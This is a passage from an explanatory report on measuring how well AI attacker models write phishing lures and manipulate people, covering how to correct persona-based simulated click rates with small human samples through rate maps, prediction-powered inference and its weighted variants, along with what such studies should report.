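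A model's rank still depends on the task. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five honest persuasion tasks and among the bottom two on all three reliable manipulative tasks. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers of the most capable models commit to assessing harmful manipulation, and Dementaviciute and colleagues warn that a low score on a single task could give false reassurance. Likewise, ranking attacker models on phishing emails does not show how they would rank in long conversations.

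### Claims that need absolute rates

Some conclusions need more than the right order of attackers. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, criticise a condition that Balog had earlier proposed with Zhang for ignoring the size of differences. In their example, two systems succeed with 10% and 20% of real users. One simulator estimates 5% and 80%, and another estimates 15% and 25%. Both have the right order, but the second is clearly more useful. They propose requiring each simulated rate to be within a chosen margin *ε* of the real one. This also guarantees the right order whenever the real rates differ by more than 2*ε*.

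Attackers A and B show what can go wrong without it.

| Question | Answer from people | Answer from personas |
|---|---|---|
| How many clicks would 10,000 emails from each attacker get? | 1,000 for A and 900 for B | 2,000 for A and 4,000 for B |
| Which attackers exceed a risk threshold of 15%? | Neither | Both |
| How successful is B compared with A? | 0.9 times as successful | Twice as successful |

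The 15% threshold is invented, but any rule that restricts a model once its lures succeed with a certain share of people requires calibrated rates. A developer without them could instead restrict a model that outperforms one already on the market, which requires only the order of the two, under the conditions above. Comparing a model with human experts also requires only their order, but it assumes that personas treat human-written and model-written lures alike, which a matched comparison would have to establish.

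The size of an improvement is harder to recover than its direction, even when the rate map is a straight line. Suppose again that *s* = 8 + 3*h*, and that a new model doubles the human click rate from 5% to 10%. The simulated rate rises from 23% to 38%, an apparent improvement of 65%. A straight line does preserve the ratio between two gains, so a version that gains twice as many points as another with people will also gain twice as many with personas. But the evaluator needs the slope of the line to convert either gain into points on the human rate, and also needs the constant to tell whether the human click rate has doubled.

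The expected number of victims also depends on how many lures attackers send, which can't be estimated from simulated targets. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, while another count fell sharply when a service offering free web domains closed. They suggest that writing the emails was probably not what limited attackers at the time. If so, even a large and correctly measured improvement in lures might have added few attacks, although each attack could still have caught more people.

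## How can a small human sample correct simulated results?

An evaluator can use a few hundred human responses to measure and correct the error in simulated results. This correction is needed even if personas rank lures perfectly, because a ranking doesn't show how many people each lure would catch. One method tests a set of anchor lures on both people and personas, fits a map from simulated to human rates, and uses it to convert the simulated rates of other lures. Another, called prediction-powered inference, takes a simulated average and adds the mean difference (human minus simulated) between people's responses and those of their own personas. The evidence for these methods comes from surveys, astronomy, biology and AI evaluation rather than phishing.

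### Why a close match is not enough

Hullman and colleagues warn against trusting a model because it matched people in a related setting. This shortcut can fail even when the match is very close. Suppose a company has 500 older and 500 younger employees, and 10% of each group click on a lure. Among their simulated personas, 15% of the older ones click and 5% of the younger ones do. The overall click rate is exactly right, and as many as 95% of the personas could respond just as their human counterparts did. Yet the simulation shows older staff clicking three times as often as younger staff, when the two groups actually click at the same rate.

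Hullman and colleagues cite a computer experiment with the same problem. A language model's labels were 90% accurate, but an analysis that treated them as real data had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. They explain that simulated responses can safely replace human ones only if the model's errors do not change the quantity of interest, and a researcher who could show that would have little need for the simulation.

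They see less risk in using simulations to decide what to test on people. A team could test 100 lures on personas and send the ten most successful to human participants. If those ten were poor choices, the team would waste some of its budget, but the published click rates would still come from people.

### Fitting a rate map to anchor lures

*Logistic regression* is the usual way to model yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. To turn a simulated rate *s* into a human rate *h*, it assumes that

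log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *a* + *b* × log(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

*h* / (1 − *h*) is the odds of a click, and working with odds keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%. Changing *a* moves all the estimates up or down, while changing *b* widens or narrows the differences between lures. A statistics program finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed human clicks most likely.

Lures A to D from the first example had human click rates of 2, 5, 10 and 20% and simulated rates of 20, 35, 50 and 80%. With 100 people per lure, the best fit is *a* = −2.43 and *b* = 0.79. A fifth lure with a simulated rate of 42% then has an estimated human rate of 6.4%, close to the 7% from linear interpolation. The regression's 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 10%, which is too narrow because the regression assumes that every lure lies exactly on the curve.

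The formula fails if none or all of the personas click on a lure, because the odds are then zero or infinite. It often helps to repeat each response. Another option is *isotonic regression*, which assumes only that the human rate never falls as the simulated rate rises.

The anchors should cover the whole range of simulated rates and include lures from several attacker models. The team must also decide how many people receive each lure. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) studies the similar problem of dividing a fixed number of human responses among survey questions before collecting any. For an average over several lures, a standard survey-sampling rule is to allocate people in proportion to the standard deviation of each lure's responses. A lure with an expected click rate of 10% would get about twice as many people as one with an expected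 rate of 2%.

### Testing the map on lures and attackers left out of the fit

A map will usually fit the lures used to build it well. A fairer test leaves out one anchor, fits the map to the rest, and predicts the missing human rate. When fitted without lure C, the map predicts a click rate of 7% for it, and the actual rate was 10%. When fitted without lure D, it predicts 38%, nearly twice the actual rate of 20%. D is the strongest lure, so the map has to extrapolate beyond the other three to predict its rate.

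The team should also leave out all of one attacker's lures at a time. Leaving out single lures doesn't test whether the map works for a new attacker model, because other lures by the same attacker remain in the fit. In the earlier example, personas clicked on attacker C's lures at twice the human rate and on attacker D's at four times the human rate. A map fitted to C's lures would halve every simulated rate, so it would predict C's other lures perfectly but put D's average at 14% instead of the human average of 7%.

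This test produces only one error per attacker, however many lures each attacker writes. Suppose the map's errors for five attackers average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A 95% prediction interval for a sixth attacker, if the errors are normally distributed, is then

±2.78 × 2 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ ±6 points.

That is wide compared with most human click rates, and it still assumes that the sixth attacker resembles the other five.

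### Prediction-powered inference, step by step

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method for combining a small set of real measurements with a large set of predictions. For an average, this method is the difference estimator, a much older tool from survey sampling.

Imagine a company with 10,200 employees, all of whom have filled in a questionnaire, so that each one has a persona. The research team picks 200 employees at random and sends them a lure. Of these, 12% click, compared with 38% of their personas. The team also gives the lure to the other 10,000 personas, and 40% of them click. The corrected estimate is

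40% + (12% − 38%) = 14%.

The personas of the 200 people have a click rate 26 percentage points higher than the people themselves, so the method subtracts 26 points from the simulated rate for the larger group. Because the 200 were chosen at random, the average error of their personas is a fair estimate of the average error for the whole group.

The result is unbiased, but it may not be precise. Its standard error is

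√(variance of the human-minus-simulated differences / 200 + variance of the further simulated responses / 10,000).

The variance of a yes-or-no response is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.1056 for the people, 0.2356 for their personas and 0.24 for the further personas. If people's responses are uncorrelated with those of their personas, the variance of the difference between them is the sum of the first two, 0.3412. The standard error of the corrected estimate is therefore √(0.3412/200 + 0.24/10,000), or about 4.2 points. Using the 200 people alone, it is √(0.1056/200), or about 2.3 points.

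| Method | Estimated click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human sample alone | 12% | 7.5% to 16.5% |
| Corrected simulation, no correlation | 14% | 5.8% to 22.2% |

The team would have done better to ignore the personas. Adding a million more personas would barely reduce the uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from the 200 pairs. Even if every employee who clicked had a persona that also clicked, the standard error would be 3.1 points.

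### Giving the personas less weight

The estimate also equals 12% + (40% − 38%). The method raises the human rate by two points because the 200 people's personas were slightly less likely to click than everyone else's. That adjustment makes sense only if a persona's likelihood of clicking is related to that of the person it represents.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the adjustment by a weight, *λ*:

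estimate = 12% + *λ* × (40% − 38%).

A weight of 0 ignores the personas, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The weight that minimises the variance is

*λ* = covariance of human and simulated responses / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of simulated responses),

where *n* is the number of people and *N* the number of further personas. If the responses are uncorrelated, the covariance and the best weight are both zero, and the standard error returns to 2.3 points.

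| Paired correlation | Best weight | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.0% | 2.30 points | 200 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 12.3% | 2.25 points | 208 |
| 0.35 | 0.23 | 12.5% | 2.16 points | 227 |
| 0.47 | 0.31 | 12.6% | 2.03 points | 255 |

The variance can fall by at most a fraction equal to the square of the paired correlation, a limit reached with a very large number of personas. That maximum reduction is 4% at a correlation of 0.2 and 49% at 0.7, so per-persona agreement matters even to someone who wants only an average.

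In this example, 38% of the personas click but only 12% of the people do, so at least 26% of the pairs must disagree. This limits the correlation between yes-or-no responses to 0.47, which rules out 0.7. Scoring each persona by its share of clicks over many repeats removes that limit. But in the university phishing logs, people seemed too inconsistent for a persona to exceed about 0.35, unless it also captures which lures work on which people. At 0.35, the 10,000 extra personas improve the estimate about as much as 27 extra people would.

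The team must also estimate the best weight from its human sample, which adds error. *PPI++* claimed that the weighted method always improves on human data alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, showed that this holds only for large samples. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.07 for 200 people and 0.24 for 20. Clicks aren't normally distributed, so these thresholds are only a rough guide.

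Mani and colleagues also found that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow when the same people's data determine both the weight and the estimate. They correct this with *cross-fitting*, which uses each half of the sample to calculate the weight for the other half. Cross-fitting raises the threshold for 200 people to about 0.10.

### Sampling lures instead of people

Simulated data can help more when the aim is to estimate an attacker's average over many lures. Suppose an attacker model writes 500 lures, and the team tests all of them on personas but only a random 40 on people. The formula now uses lures in place of employees, so it depends on the correlation between the lures' human and simulated click rates. That correlation could plausibly reach 0.7 if the personas rank lures well, even if they predict individuals poorly, and the variance of the estimate would then fall by nearly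 half.

This correlation is harder to achieve when few people receive each lure. If 50 people receive each lure and about 10% click, chance alone gives the observed rates a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points. If the true rates vary across lures with a standard deviation of 5 points, even a simulator that predicted every true rate exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.76 with the observed rates.

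### How much simulated responses have helped so far

A model that predicts the outcome well can greatly reduce the amount of human data needed. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 449 human-labelled images to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, but only 189 when they added predictions from a computer vision model.

People's decisions are much harder to predict. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone would have been, a gain of about 13%. In another study, which used 100 human responses from each of two surveys, the gain was at most 14%.

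Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, found even smaller gains. They tested 83 outcomes from two large US surveys and drew additional profiles from census data on more than three million people. The best language models increased the effective sample size for averages by only 2.6% in the health survey and 2.8% in the opinion survey. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier answers increased it by 7% to 12%.

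Language models compared better with conventional models when there were few earlier answers to train on. GPT-5 mini's predictions of how people rated their own health correlated with the real ratings at 0.44, compared with 0.33 for a conventional model trained on 100 people's answers and 0.46 for one trained on 1,000. A company with years of phishing records should therefore try putting predictions from an ordinary click model into the same formula. Personas may be more useful for a new type of lure with no click history.

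Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the correction would be equally satisfied with that data alone. For the click rate of a single lure, the human data alone will often be enough.

### When the new case differs from the anchors

A straight line fits anchors A to D about as well as the logistic curve, and both come within two percentage points of every human rate. But for a new lure that catches 97% of personas, the line predicts a human rate of 25% and the curve predicts 58%. The anchors aren't enough to determine which is right, because the strongest of them caught only 80% of personas. Prediction-powered inference can also be wrong about untested lures. If the team picks the most promising lures for its human test instead of choosing at random, the average error on those lures may not apply to the rest. The team can correct for this only if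 it knows how likely each lure was to be chosen.

The correction can fail when the human sample comes from a different population than the one the personas describe. If the 200 people were students and the 10,000 further personas described office staff, the formula would still give 14%, even if only 5% of the staff would click. When the groups differ in known ways, such as job role, the team can give more weight to people from under-represented roles, but weighting can't fix a difference nobody recorded. Wei and Zhu also note that the method doesn't correct for people who decline to take part, who may be warier than those who agree.

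When a team updates its simulator, it needs to rerun the matched personas as well as the full set. Suppose an update raises the click rate of the 10,000 personas from 40% to 50%. If the team keeps the old figure of 38% for the 200 matched personas, its estimate rises from 14% to 50% + (12% − 38%) = 24%, although people's behavior hasn't changed. If it reruns the matched personas and their rate also rises by ten points, the estimate stays at 14%. The team can reuse the human responses. Newer models won't necessarily need a smaller correction. In the customer-service tests by Zhou and colleagues, the calibration error was 9.6 points with GPT-4o as the customer and 17.2 points with GPT-5.1.

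Simulated results for a new attacker are the hardest to correct without new human data. Personas clicked on attacker C's lures 11 percentage points too often on average. Subtracting 11 points from attacker D's simulated average of 28% gives 17%, but the true figure is 7%. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, warn that sharing an average correction between tasks introduces bias if the errors differ even mildly.

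Their solution combines the two methods by fitting a map to all the other tasks, applying it to the new one, and then correcting the remaining error with a few human responses from the new task. They tried this on 72 comparisons of how chatbots answer election questions when told different things about the user. GPT-5 mini scored how similar the answers were in meaning, and people rated 40 pairs of answers in each comparison. Using the other comparisons gave narrower confidence intervals than standard prediction-powered inference. The researchers also proved that, once the new task has its own best weight, a straight-line map from other tasks adds nothing in large samples, so the map has to capture a curve to be useful.

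The map fitted to C's lures predicts 14% for attacker D. If the team then tested a random sample of D's lures on people, it would find the map's predictions about 7 points too high and correct the estimate to roughly 7%. An inaccurate map makes the corrected estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

The new human sample may still have to be large. Distinguishing C's 11% from D's 7% with 80% power takes about 800 people per attacker, and a paired correlation of 0.35 would reduce this only to about 700. A team might want to test fewer people by concentrating on the attackers with the closest results. The basic method doesn't allow earlier results to influence what is tested next, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends it to allow this when ranking models by human preferences.

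### What to report

Readers need enough detail to judge whether a correction applies to their own case. A study that corrects simulated click or disclosure rates should report:

- the exact versions of the simulated target and the attacker models, with the persona instructions, the settings and the number of repeats;
- how the team recruited people, how many declined or dropped out, and where the descriptions for any further personas came from;
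- how it chose the anchor lures, what types they were, and how many people received each one;
- the human rate, the raw simulated rate and the corrected rate side by side, each with a confidence interval;
- the paired correlation, the weight given to the personas, and the number of extra people that the simulated data were worth;
- for a rate map, its formula, the range of simulated rates among the anchors, and its errors on left-out lures and on each left-out attacker;
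- which estimates fall outside that range or concern an attacker with no human data.

Wei and Zhu recommend publishing the survey-only estimate next to the augmented one so readers can see how much the predictions changed the answer. The team should also name its correction method in the plan it writes before seeing the human results.
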